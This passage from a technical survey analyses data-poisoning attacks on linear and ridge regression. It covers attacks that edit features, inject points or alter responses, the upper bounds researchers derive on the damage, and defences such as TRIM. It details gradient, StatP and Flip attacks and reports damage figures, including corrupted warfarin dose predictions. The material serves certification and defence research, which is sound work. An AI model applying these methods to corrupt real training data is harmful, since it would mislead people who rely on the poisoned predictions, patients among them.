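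Injected points always have bounded effects because they can only add to K, whereas edits can also subtract from it. Let σ be the smallest singular value of X, which is the shortest length a weighted sum of the features can have when the vector of weights has length 1. An edit of size σ can shrink this sum to zero, so that one feature becomes a combination of the others and least squares no longer has a unique solution. An edit slightly smaller than σ can leave the sum close to zero, and fitting the data with what remains may take enormous coefficients. Li and colleagues conclude that the damage is unbounded once η reaches σ.

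With one feature, we can work out the full range of slopes an attacker can produce. On the three points σ is 3, and a budget η below 3 allows any slope from 3/(3 + η) to 3/(3 − η). A budget of 1 allows slopes from 0.75 to 1.5, a budget of 2 allows slopes up to 3, and a budget of 2.9 up to 30. With ridge regression, however, no edit of the features can make the length of β̂ exceed ‖y‖/(2√λ), so with λ = 1 the slope stays at or below 1.5 for any budget.

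When there are several features, Li and colleagues assume η < σ and set ‖c‖ ≤ 1 and ‖d‖ ≤ η. The target coefficient is a ratio of two quartics in c and d, but fixing either vector makes it a ratio of two quadratics in the other. Beck and Teboulle's semidefinite reformulation optimises such a ratio over a ball exactly, under a condition that Li and colleagues verify for all η < σ. Li and colleagues' algorithm finds the best c for the current d by solving this semidefinite program and then a trust-region problem, finds the best d for the new c, and repeats.

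The objective cannot get worse at any step, so its values converge. Li and colleagues also prove that every limit point is a critical point, meaning that no small allowed change to c and d improves the objective to first order. They do not prove global optimality, because optimising each vector exactly while the other is fixed can miss the best pair. Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants to maximise 2c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ over vectors c and d of length at most 1. If d = (0, 1), the best c is (0, 1), and if c = (0, 1), the best d is (0, 1), so the algorithm stops with a value of 1. The optimum, c = d = (1, 0), gives 2. A random start would almost certainly avoid this point, but the convergence theorem doesn't exclude other suboptimal limit points.

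The main test tried to lower the fourth coefficient in the Istanbul regression, with budgets up to σ = 0.053. Spread over all 536 × 7 entries, an edit of that size has a root mean square of less than 0.001. Li and colleagues averaged results over 100 random starts and ran gradient descent with step sizes of 1/(1 + t), 10/(1 + t) and 100/(1 + t) at step t. All the algorithms stopped when the objective changed by less than 10⁻⁵. The alternating method reached much lower values, especially for budgets near σ, where gradient descent became unstable. Li and colleagues report in the preprint that it also converged several orders of magnitude faster. These results show that the alternating method searches better than gradient descent, but not how far its attacks are from the worst case.

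A ceiling is easy to compute. If r is the vector of clean residuals, any edit of size η < σ satisfies

‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ η‖β‖/(σ − η) + η‖r‖/(σ − η)².

The bound follows from writing β̂ − β as the pseudo-inverse of the edited matrix times the clean model's errors on the edited data. It holds for edits of any rank. On the three points, r is zero and the bound gives the exact maximum slope, 3/(3 − η). The bound can be very loose when the residuals are large.

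A second test used data on 1,599 red wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score. The attacker edited the training features to enlarge the density coefficient, which was originally close to zero. Li and colleagues found a low error on the edited training data and a very large error on the untouched test wines, so a user who checked only the training error would see no sign of the attack.

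### Perturbing every record

Some attackers can alter all the features by more than a rank-one matrix. Narang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning for Linear Models*, let the attacker perturb every record and leave the responses alone. The aim is to make the training data hard to fit, so the attacker maximises the smallest loss that ridge regression can achieve on the altered data:

‖y‖² − y^T X U^{-1} X^T y, with U = X^T X + λI.

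Maximising this expression would be a convex problem if U were a free variable instead of being defined by an equation. Narang and colleagues relax that equation, requiring only that U − X^T X − λI have no negative eigenvalues. Every real attack still satisfies this condition, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the training loss that a real attack can cause.

This ceiling is useless because it always equals ‖y‖², the loss from predicting zero everywhere, even if the attacker can change nothing. The subtracted term shrinks as U grows, and nothing limits U from above. Narang and colleagues recognise that U is unbounded and propose two remedies, which differ in what they prove.

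The first remedy computes the lowest and highest values each entry of U can take when every feature moves by at most ρ, and adds these limits to the problem. Real attacks satisfy them, so the result is still an upper bound. The second adds a penalty, κ times the trace of U (the sum of its diagonal entries), to discourage large U. The penalty also lowers the objective value of real attacks, so the optimum may no longer be an upper bound.

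On the three points with λ = 0 and ρ = 0.5, the worst attack changes the features to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and produces a training loss of 0.74. The different versions give:

| Version | Value | Valid ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on U | 9 | Yes |
| Limits on U | 6.14 | Yes |
| Penalty with κ = 1 | −4 | No |

Adding back κ times the largest trace any real attack can have, which is 14.75 here, repairs the penalised version. This gives a valid upper bound for every κ. The lowest of these bounds is again 6.14, at κ of about 0.19. Narang and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty weight by cross-validation, and use 0.01 in their tests, without this correction.

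Those tests used synthetic data with 100 records and 10 features, and a single semidefinite program took about 20 seconds. Narang and colleagues retrained the regression on the altered features from each solution. Perturbations of size 0.5 per record, where the average record had length 3.06, raised the training loss from below 10 to almost 100. Because the regression was retrained, this loss is a primal bound, whichever version produced the attack. They also plotted a valid upper bound, derived by having the learner commit to its coefficients before the attacker moves. The loss followed a similar trend to this bound but stayed below it.

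They also solve one case exactly, for λ = 0 and a limit ε on the spectral norm of the edit (its largest singular value). To create a training loss, the attacker needs a unit vector u orthogonal to every altered feature column, which makes the loss at least (u · y)². The smallest edit that achieves this is −uu^T X, with spectral norm ‖X^T u‖, so the attacker maximises (u · y)² subject to ‖X^T u‖ ≤ ε. After rescaling, the problem has a single quadratic constraint, and the S-lemma lets the attacker solve it exactly by searching for one number. The optimal edit has rank one, so edits of higher rank don't increase the training loss any further.

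Maximising the training loss can be a poor way to corrupt the model, though. On the three points with ε = 1, the optimal edit produces a training loss of 1 but leaves the slope at 1 and the clean error at zero. An edit of the same size chosen to change the slope moves it to 1.5 and raises the clean error to 2.25. The same thing happens whenever the original data lie exactly on a line or plane. This may help explain a result that puzzled Narang and colleagues. Their synthetic data had little noise, and their poisoned models did badly on the original data at small perturbations but well again at a perturbation size of about 1.

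### When a convex problem gives a bound

The optimum of a convex problem is an upper bound on the attacker's true optimum if every allowed attack has a counterpart in the convex problem that scores at least as high as the damage the attack really does. In Lasserre's hierarchy, the counterpart consists of the products of the attack's coordinates, and its score equals the damage. The McCormick relaxations that global solvers use for products of two variables also meet this condition. Narang and colleagues' penalised problem does not, because the worst attack on the three points has a true loss of 0.74 but a much lower penalised score.

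If the solver stops early, its current pseudo-moments don't give a bound, which requires a feasible solution of the dual problem. For the lowest slope on the three points, the multiplier 0.0759 from the eigenvalue calculation is such a solution.

A good bound doesn't imply a good attack, or vice versa. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), tighter relaxations improved the certificates but did not help find the optimal attack. A separate heuristic was more useful for that. In one classification test, the solver proved optimality within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. For six or more, it still returned a valid upper bound.

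## Upper bounds from exchanging the order of moves

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data first and the learner then fits a regression to the result. If the learner instead had to fix the coefficients before the attacker chose the data, the problem would often be convex. The optimum of this reversed problem is an upper bound on the training loss in the original one. Sato and colleagues used this exchange to bound the error of lines fitted to ranks, and Narang and colleagues used it to get the upper bound in their tests.

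### When the coefficients come first

Robust least squares is older than research on data poisoning and starts from data that may be wrong by a limited amount. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, choose the coefficients that minimise the worst-case residual, meaning the length of the error vector under the least favourable data allowed. Suppose that only the features can be wrong, and that the true feature matrix is X + Δ, where the squares of the entries of Δ sum to at most ρ². For fixed β, the error vector is (y − Xβ) − Δβ. Since Δβ has length at most ρ‖β‖, the worst case is to point it directly away from the existing error vector, which gives

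max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖ = ‖y − Xβ‖ + ρ‖β‖.

The right-hand side is convex in β and has a penalty on ‖β‖ in place of the unknown data errors. If the responses can also contain errors, with a joint limit on all the errors, the penalty becomes ρ√(1 + ‖β‖²).

El Ghaoui and Lebret minimise the worst-case residual with a second-order cone program, a convex problem with limits on the lengths of vectors. Solving it takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of X. With r = y − Xβ, and where r and β are nonzero, setting the gradient to zero gives X^T r = λβ with λ = ρ‖r‖/‖β‖. This is the ridge regression equation with a penalty that depends on the data, so an analyst who knows how inaccurate the data may be can compute λ instead of guessing it. On the three points, the worst-case residual is 3|1 − β| + ρ|β|. The robust slope stays at 1 when ρ is below 3 and drops to 0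 when ρ is above 3, whereas any positive fixed ridge penalty shrinks the slope.

In the same year, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues solved a similar problem in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997). They wanted to avoid treating data errors as having a larger effect than the assumed limits allow. The shape of the limit determines the penalty. *Robust Regression and Lasso*, by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, gives each feature column its own limit, which leads to a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) covers losses that take the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the errors. With a limit on the ordinary length of Δ, the penalty formula gives the true worst case only if p is 1, 2 or infinite, and an upper bound for other values of p.

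### People who respond to a published model

The data errors in robust least squares have no purpose beyond making the fit worse. Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, consider people who want a particular prediction, such as customers hoping for a lower insurance quote. The learner has a verified training set that lists each person's true features x, true response y and desired prediction z. After the learner fixes β, each person reports the features x̂ that minimise

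(x̂ · β − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where γ is the cost of misreporting. Economists call a game in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game.

The prediction for the altered features is (x · β + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖β‖²/γ. This is a weighted average of the honest prediction, x · β, and the desired one, z. Larger coefficients make misreporting more effective, so they give z more weight.

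Suppose that all three people in the example want a prediction of 0 and that γ = 4. If the learner uses the clean slope of 1, the people reduce their features by a fifth and the squared error is 0.36. If the learner uses a slope of 2, the people halve their features and every prediction is exactly right, so a learner who expects the manipulation can sometimes cancel it completely.

Choosing β is a non-convex problem because β appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the prediction. Bishop and colleagues solve it exactly by bisection. They guess the lowest achievable error, use a semidefinite program to check whether the learner can do better, and halve the search interval. The S-lemma makes each check exact. Bishop and colleagues tested the method on the medical costs of 1,338 people who each wanted a prediction $300 below their true cost. When γ was above 0.5, its predictions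 were at least $120 more accurate on average than those of ridge regression.

*Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) replaces the repeated semidefinite programs with a single least-squares problem on a sphere. The new variables are 2β/(√γ(1 + α)) and (α − 1)/(α + 1), whose squares sum to 1. In the example, a slope of 2 becomes the point (1, 0) on the unit circle.

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves the sphere problem with a faster iterative method. The weakness in its proof of global optimality is that it treats every KKT point as a global optimum. If we minimise (r − ½)² subject to r² = 1, both r = 1 and r = −1 satisfy the KKT conditions, but only r = 1 is optimal. With a large enough step penalty, the iteration can stay at r = −1. A user can still certify the output by checking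 the multiplier against the eigenvalues, as in the trust-region problem for response attacks.

Wei and colleagues describe the manipulated records as training data. But in their equations, too, people respond to coefficients the learner has already chosen, whereas a poisoner has to act before training.

### When training comes last

A poisoner who wants a large training loss solves a max–min problem, with the maximum over data sets and the minimum over coefficients. Exchanging the maximum and minimum never lowers the value, as with the lines fitted to ranks.

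The upper bound from exchanging the order of moves is sometimes exact. Suppose the attacker edits the features by some Δ within the limit ρ, λ is 0, and there are more records than features. The greatest residual length the attacker can force on the refitted regression then equals the robust optimum, the minimum over β of ‖y − Xβ‖ + ρ‖β‖. By convex duality, this minimum equals the maximum of u · y over vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and ‖X^T u‖ ≤ ρ. The exact attack that Narang and colleagues found maximises the same expression over vectors of length exactly 1. If the best u is shorter than 1, the robust fit has no residual, so y is a weighted sum of the features. We can then extend u to length 1 in a direction orthogonal to every feature without changing u · y, so the two maxima are equal. On the three points with ρ = 1, both orders give a residual of length 1.

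For injected points, the exchange goes back to Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their experiments were on classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument works for regression too. Let L(β) be the summed loss on the honest data, ℓ the loss on one point, and F the set of points the attacker may inject. In their setting, F contains the points that a filter for outliers lets through. After an attack with q points,

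clean loss ≤ clean loss + loss on the injected points ≤ min over β of U(β),

where U(β) = L(β) + q · max over (x₀, y₀) in F of ℓ(β; x₀, y₀).

The first step requires only that losses are never negative. Training minimises the middle expression, so the second step is the max–min exchange. Once β is fixed, the attacker does best by putting all q points in the single worst place, so the search is over one point instead of q. U is also convex whenever the loss is, even if F is a list of separate points, because U is a maximum of convex functions.

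Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm minimises U over q rounds. In each round, it finds the allowed point with the largest loss under the current model, records U as an upper bound, adds the point to the attack, and moves the model in the direction that reduces the loss on the honest data and the new point. After the last round, it returns the lowest recorded bound and the q points as an attack.

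An online learner's regret is the amount by which its total loss over all rounds exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight. Here, the loss in each round is the ceiling recorded in that round, and the best single model is the one trained on the honest data plus the attack. The gap between the ceiling and the training loss the attack causes is therefore at most the average regret. For the standard algorithms, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√q, so with many injected points both the attack and the ceiling are nearly optimal.

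With few points, the ceiling can exceed the highest loss the attacker can achieve. Suppose the honest data consist of the single point (1, 0), and the attacker can inject only copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1). For q injections, the ceiling is the minimum over β of β² + q(1 + |β|)², which is q, reached at β = 0. With two injections, the attacker adds one of each, the slope stays at 0, and the training loss of 2 equals the ceiling. With one injection, the slope moves to 0.5 or −0.5 and the loss is only 0.5. The attacker could reach the ceiling of 1 only by injecting half a point in each place. With three injections, the highest loss is 2.75 and the ceiling is 3.

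### What the original experiments found

Steinhardt and colleagues make two assumptions to apply the upper bound to errors on new data. First, the data set is large enough, or the model regularised enough, that losses on clean training data and on new data are close. Second, the filter does not remove so many clean points that the model changes much.

The first tests gave the filter the true centre of each class, which no real defender would know. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the certified test error was at most 7% even when the attacker added 30% more data, and on photographs of dogs and fish it was at most 10%. No tested attack raised the error above 4% on either dataset. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. For text, the upper bound was far above the error that attacks achieved, because the bound allowed fractional word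 counts.

When the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, the error on the digits reached 40% with 30% poison. The 7% certificate doesn't cover this case because it assumes a filter that the attacker cannot influence. With an estimated centre, the injected points change which points the filter allows, so the proof that the gap vanishes no longer works.

The computation requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore intend the upper bounds for comparing defences at the design stage, and Costa and colleagues suggest a similar use for bounds from global solvers. Steinhardt and colleagues also ran a gradient attack as a baseline, and it seemed to get stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu's paper describes the attacker's cost as convex, but Steinhardt and colleagues report that Mei and Zhu told them this description was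 incorrect.

### The ceiling for ridge regression

With squared loss and points of length at most η, we don't need an online algorithm. The error of β on an injected point is y₀ − x₀ · β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most η²(1 + ‖β‖²), so

clean error ≤ total training loss ≤ min over β of [‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² + qη²(1 + ‖β‖²)],

where the total training loss includes the ridge penalty. Apart from the constant qη², the expression in brackets is a ridge objective with penalty λ + qη². Its minimum is at β_r = (K + qη²I)^{-1}b, the shrunken fit that also determines the centre of the ellipsoid of reachable coefficients.

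For the three points with λ = 0 and one injected point of length at most 3, the expression is 9(1 − β)² + 9(1 + β²). Any β gives a valid ceiling. Both β = 0 and β = 1 give 18, and the lowest ceiling is 13.5, at β = ½. The worst points for this slope are (−1.34, 2.68) and its mirror image. If the attacker injects either of them, the refitted slope is

(9 − 3.6)/(9 + 1.8) = ½.

The clean points then contribute 2.25 to the training loss and the injected point contributes 11.25, for a total of 13.5. This equals the upper bound, so no allowed point causes a larger training loss.

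The gap is zero for every data set, number of points and ridge penalty. If the attacker injects q copies of the worst point for β_r, the training equation becomes (K + qη²I)β = b at β = β_r, so refitting the regression gives β_r. An attacker who maximises the training loss under a length limit therefore changes the model only as much as raising its ridge penalty by qη² would.

### A zero gap for the wrong objective

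The point (−1.34, 2.68) is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to spoil predictions on honest data. Its clean error is 2.25, while the ellipsoid shows that the best attack reaches 4.20.

| Injected point | New slope | Clean error | Error on injected point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.34, 2.68) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 11.25 | 13.5 |
| (2.42, −1.77) | 0.317 | 4.20 | 6.45 | 10.65 |
| (3, 0) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

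The first and third points produce the same model, so they do the same harm, but the total training loss is three times as high for the first. Most of that loss comes from the model's error on the point that the attacker made up.

A zero gap certifies an attack as optimal only for the objective used to compute the gap. Here that objective is the total training loss, and (−1.34, 2.68) is optimal for it. The ceiling of 13.5 is also a valid limit on clean error, but it is more than three times the largest clean error possible. A better solver cannot lower the ceiling, because 13.5 is already the exact optimum of the problem being solved. The ceiling is relatively looser for a small budget. With η = 1 it is 1.90, while the largest possible clean error is 0.135.

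The mismatch can make the upper bound useless on realistic data. The earlier estimate had ten uncorrelated features, a regression that explains half the variance, and an attacker who adds 5% more records of ordinary size. The mean squared error on the honest records is 0.50 before the attack. The attack that maximises training loss raises it to 0.56, and the ellipsoid bound shows that no attack can raise it above 0.64. Exchanging the order of moves gives an upper bound of 1.23, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every record.

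On the image data of Steinhardt and colleagues, the upper bound was much closer to the clean loss because the model fitted the injected points almost perfectly, except in the smallest attacks. Their classifiers used the hinge loss, which is zero for any point far enough on the correct side of the boundary. With squared loss and a length limit, by contrast, the worst point always has a squared error of at least η², so the injected points' contribution to the excess cannot disappear.

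The exchange also works for a separate limit on each coordinate, where the ellipsoid gives only an outer bound. If every coordinate lies between −c and c, the worst squared error is c²(1 + s)², where s is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the introductory example, with one point and c = 4, this gives a ceiling of 25 on the training loss. The point (−2.25, 4) reaches that ceiling by bringing the slope to 0, with a clean error of 9. The point (4, −4) causes a smaller training loss, 23.04, but the largest possible clean error, 14.75. The outer ellipsoid gives a ceiling of 15.4 on clean error, so even here it is much more informative than the exchange's ceiling of 25.

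Later work on certified regression places bounds on prediction error itself, instead of using the poisoned training loss as a substitute for damage, but it covers other training methods. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, use the median of several models' predictions. If each training record influences only a few of the models, an attacker must corrupt many records to move the median far. Their method could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when 1% of the training set was corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% was. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) tracks lower and upper limits on the model's parameters through training and uses them to derive an upper bound on the mean squared error for test data.

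### Aiming at a chosen model

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to choose the model the attacker wants first. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) takes this target β* as given. At each step, the attacker trains on the current data and adds the allowed point where the current model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most. These points pull the training towards the target because the target fits them better than the current model does.

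Suppose the target slope for the three points is 0 and each injected point can have length 3. The first injected point, (2.55, −1.58), lowers the slope from 1 to 0.32. The second, (2.28, −1.95), lowers it to 0.026. A third would overshoot to −0.16, so the attacker should stop at two.

Suya and colleagues prove that the attack converges to any target model that some training set could produce, if the training objective is sufficiently curved. They measure distance from the target as the largest amount by which the trained model's loss on an allowed point exceeds the target's. After T poisoning points, this distance is at most of order log T/T for the best model reached so far, though not necessarily for the latest one. The proof uses regret, like that of Steinhardt and colleagues, and the bound is lower for targets that fit the honest data well.

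They also prove a lower bound on the number of points required. Let F(β) = ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², and suppose that q injected points make β* the trained model. No other β can then have a lower total loss on the honest and injected data. Whatever advantage β has on the honest data, the injected points must cancel, so

q ≥ [F(β*) − F(β)] / max over (x₀, y₀) of [(y₀ − x₀ · β)² − (y₀ − x₀ · β*)²]

for every β with a positive numerator. In the example, comparing the target with the clean slope of 1 gives q ≥ 0.62, so at least one point is necessary. Comparing it with a slope of 0.1 gives q ≥ 1.81, and the bound approaches 2 as the comparison slope approaches 0. Two points are therefore necessary. They are also enough, since two copies of (2.12, −2.12) bring the slope exactly to 0.

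Under a length limit, the lower bound is exact for every target, apart from rounding up to a whole number. As β approaches β*, the bound approaches the energy required, as given by the ellipsoid, divided by η². This also explains why Suya and colleagues get useful bounds by trying every model the attack passes through, since the later models are close to the target.

Suya and colleagues again experimented on classifiers, but they note that the method also applies to regression if the response is treated as one more feature. To make a support vector machine misclassify a chosen group in census data, the attack used 1,866 points, and the lower bound was 1,667. On the digits and the dog and fish images, the attack used between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many points as the lower bound, so more efficient attacks may exist for those datasets. The bounds apply to the number of points needed to produce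 a given target model. They don't show that the target was the most harmful one available, and Suya and colleagues chose their targets with a heuristic.

They report no lower bounds for logistic regression, because they could find the maximum in the denominator only approximately. Underestimating the denominator makes the lower bound too high, and therefore invalid. For ridge regression under a length limit, the maximum is an eigenvalue and easy to compute. With separate limits on each coordinate, finding the maximum is a nonconvex quadratic problem, but any proven upper bound on the maximum can replace it in the denominator, which gives a valid but weaker lower bound on q.

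## Attacks found by local search

No exact method is known for an attacker who injects several points, faces a separate limit on each coordinate, and wants to maximise the clean error. Most published attacks on regression are of this kind, and researchers usually find them by local search. They start from some poisoned data, find a small change that does more damage, make it, and repeat until no small change helps. This gives a primal bound, but most experiments report no dual bound to compare it with.

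### Replacing training with an equation

In Mei and Zhu's general method, the attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures the size of the alterations. The method replaces the training problem with its KKT conditions, which for ridge regression amount to setting the gradient of the training loss to zero.

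This equation links the coefficients to the data even when the coefficients have no formula. When the attacker changes the data slightly, the coefficients must shift so that the equation still holds, and the implicit function theorem gives the size of the shift. The attacker can then take a step that lowers the attacker's objective, return to the nearest allowed data set if the step went outside the limits, retrain the model and repeat. The method requires a convex training problem and data that can change continuously, so it doesn't cover flipped labels.

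Mei and Zhu's regression experiment uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares with an intercept gives a slope of −0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. The attacker can change only the responses and wants to hide the trend by raising the slope to zero.

If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series by adding 0.1 × (year − 1950) days to each value, so no value changes by more than 5 days. The best attack alters only one value if effort is the sum of absolute changes. The first and last years have the most influence on the slope, and Mei and Zhu change the last. If the original slope is exactly −0.1, this takes about 172 extra frozen days in 2000, whereas the absolute changes in the tilted series add up to 255 days. Checking extreme data points for tampering, as Mei and Zhu suggest, could expose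 the single large change but probably not the tilt.

With the features fixed, both attacks are optimal solutions to convex problems and have closed forms. Mei and Zhu used gradient search only against classifiers. In one example, they used it to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit". The attack they found required an effort of 232, compared with 390 for a baseline that set the word's frequency to zero in every email, but the experiment does not show how much lower the effort could go.

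### The gradient for ridge regression

For ridge regression we can do the differentiation by hand. Suppose the attacker has injected (x₀, y₀), and let P = K + x₀x₀^T. The training equation is Pβ̂ = b + y₀x₀. If the point moves by a small amount (dx, dy), the coefficients move by dβ̂, where

P dβ̂ = −e dx − (β̂ · dx)x₀ + x₀ dy, with e = x₀ · β̂ − y₀.

Here e is the poisoned model's error on the injected point. The attacker wants to know how the objective A(β̂) changes, and can find out by solving one linear system, Pv = ∇A(β̂). The derivatives are then

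∂A/∂y₀ = v · x₀ and ∂A/∂x₀ = −e v − (v · x₀)β̂.

If the attacker injects several points, P includes all of them, and the same v gives the derivatives for every point. A full gradient therefore takes little more computation than retraining the model.

For the three points with λ = 0 and an injected point at (1, 2), whose coordinates must stay between −4 and 4, the slope is 1.1, P is 10 and e is −0.9. The clean error, 9(β̂ − 1)², has derivative 1.8 with respect to the slope, so v is 0.18. The derivative of the clean error is 0.18 with respect to the injected point's response and −0.036 with respect to its feature, so the attacker should raise the response and slightly lower the feature.

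Repeating small steps of this kind leads to the point (1.5, 4), where the slope is 4/3 and the clean error is 1. No small move from there does more damage, but the most damaging allowed point, (4, −4), gives a clean error of 14.75. The first steps pushed the slope up, and the search would have to undo that damage before it could reach the better attack. A quarter of the possible starting points lead to (1.5, 4) or its mirror image, and almost all the others lead to (4, −4) or its mirror image.

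When the attacker has only two coordinates to choose, local search can find the best attack with a few random starts. A realistic attack may involve a hundred points with hundreds of features each, and nobody knows how many starts that would take.

### Moving features and responses together

Jagielski and colleagues built on an attack that Xiao and colleagues had designed against classifiers. That attack changes only the features, because a class label cannot change gradually. The response in a regression can change gradually, so Jagielski and colleagues let the search change both the features and the response.

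All variables are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each injected point starts as a copy of a random training record, with its response y replaced by 1 − y or by 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. The search updates the points one at a time and retrains the model after each update. The attacker maximises the error on either the clean training data or separate validation data.

They tested the attack on three data sets:

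| Data | Records available | Features after encoding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 5,700 | 167 | Dose of the blood thinner warfarin |
| Loans | 887,383 | 89 | Interest rate |
| House prices | 1,460 | 275 | Sale price |

They took 1,400 records from each dataset and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. Poison made up between 4% and 20% of the training set, and they averaged the results over five runs.

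In the most extreme case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. With 20% poison, the median change in the warfarin dose predicted by ridge regression was 151%, and for a tenth of patients the change was at least 460%.

The largest gain over the older attack was a 6.83-fold increase in test error, against a lasso regression (which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients) on house-price data. With 20% poison, the older attack produced a test error of 0.054. Letting the search change the responses as well lowered this to 0.052. Also switching the attacker's objective from training error to validation error raised it to 0.369, so nearly all of the gain depended on the new objective.

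Rounding the starting responses also helped, raising the error from 0.054 to 0.172 with the older attack's other settings. Letting the search change the responses as well left the error at 0.172. This is expected for ridge regression, because with fixed features the clean error is largest when every response is at an end of its range, so changing a response that already starts at the right end cannot increase the error.

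Jagielski and colleagues also designed a fast attack, StatP, that doesn't use gradients. The attacker draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data and rounds each feature to 0 or 1. They then query the model at each point and set the response to its minimum or maximum value, whichever gives the larger loss. On house price data, StatP took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the gradient attack on ridge regression.

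StatP was usually weaker than the best gradient attack, but on the loan data with lasso it caused 11% more error. The gradient search could have chosen the same points, so it probably missed a better attack, though this isn't certain because the search maximised validation error and the comparison used test error. Jagielski and colleagues found the loan data harder to poison in general, and suggest that this is because loans don't fit a linear model well. Part of the apparent robustness may come from a poor search, since a much simpler method did better there.

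They also tested attackers with less knowledge, by building attacks on a substitute data set and using them against the original model. In some cases these attacks did more damage than attacks built with full knowledge of the training data, up to 30% more for ridge regression and 78% more for lasso. An attacker with full knowledge could have injected the same points, so in those cases the full-knowledge attacks were not the strongest available.

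Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the regression and keeps only the records with the smallest errors. In most of their tests, the error stayed within 1% of the clean model's. But TRIM is also a local search, so it may not find the global optimum of the trimmed problem, and its theoretical guarantee covers only that optimum.

### Later attacks on the same data

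Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, keep the gradient search and change the objective. Their attacker maximises the loss on the honest and injected points together, relative to the loss on the honest points alone. They used the three data sets of Jagielski and colleagues and a fourth on bicycle rentals, with five runs each. With 20% poison, they report these mean squared errors for ridge regression:

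| Data | Attack of Jagielski and colleagues | Attack of Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Loans | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.036 | 0.15 |

The newer attack also did better with the three other types of regression that Wen and colleagues tested, but some of this advantage may come from how they measured damage. They explain the gain by the attack's effect on the training-set error. If the training set includes the injected points, the comparison favours an attack that maximises this error. In the three-point example, the attack that maximises total training loss did only about half as much damage to predictions on honest data as the best attack.

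Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For lasso on house prices with 20% poison, Wen and colleagues (2020) measured 0.085 for the earlier attack and 0.10 for their own, but Jagielski and colleagues had reported 0.369 for their best attack in that setting. The two papers may have used different data splits, penalties or versions of the attack, so the 2020 comparison doesn't show that the earlier attack was weaker at its best.

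In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) describe an attacker who has a substitute data set and picks the records whose responses could move furthest within the allowed range. The attacker moves each of these responses to the far end of its range and injects the records with their features unchanged. The attack uses no gradients or knowledge of the model. For ridge regression, it agrees with the rule that the best responses lie at the ends of their ranges, but it doesn't optimise the features.

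Müller and colleagues tested this attack, called Flip, on 26 data sets, with four linear and three nonlinear types of regression. Adding 4% poison roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models. They also tested it with 2% poison on a data set of warfarin doses. That data came from 59 research groups and individuals, so 2% is about what the average contributor supplied. The average error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 22%. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, was almost unaffected.

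Müller and colleagues describe Flip as stronger than the previous state of the art. Their evidence comes from nonlinear models, where StatP had little effect. With 10% poison, for example, it raised a neural network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. They don't compare Flip directly with the gradient attack on linear models, so it is unclear which does more damage there.

*Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021 preprint, published as a book chapter in 2026) replaces training with its optimality conditions. KNITRO, a general-purpose nonlinear solver, then optimises the features of the injected points and the regression coefficients at the same time, while the responses stay fixed. KNITRO finds local optima and does not certify that they are global.

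The attacker can optimise all the points at once or in small batches, adding each batch to the training data as fixed records before optimising the next. Şuvak and colleagues introduced batches to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a poor local optimum, and report that their attacks beat a benchmark from the literature on two data sets. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that these attacks were stronger than gradient descent in almost all cases.

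Guedes-Ayala and colleagues reran the batch attack as a baseline for their own attack on data with categorical features. They used 300 training records and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. As the amount of poison rose from 4% to 20%, the mean squared error under the batch attack rose from 0.0107 to 0.0270 on house prices and from 0.0038 to 0.0251 on the health data.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the attack. In the original version, the attacker chooses each batch of poisoning points without taking later batches into account. The improved attack starts with all the poisoning points in the training data, then optimises one batch at a time while holding the others fixed. This raised the error by between 0.01% and 7.79%, with the largest increases on house prices.

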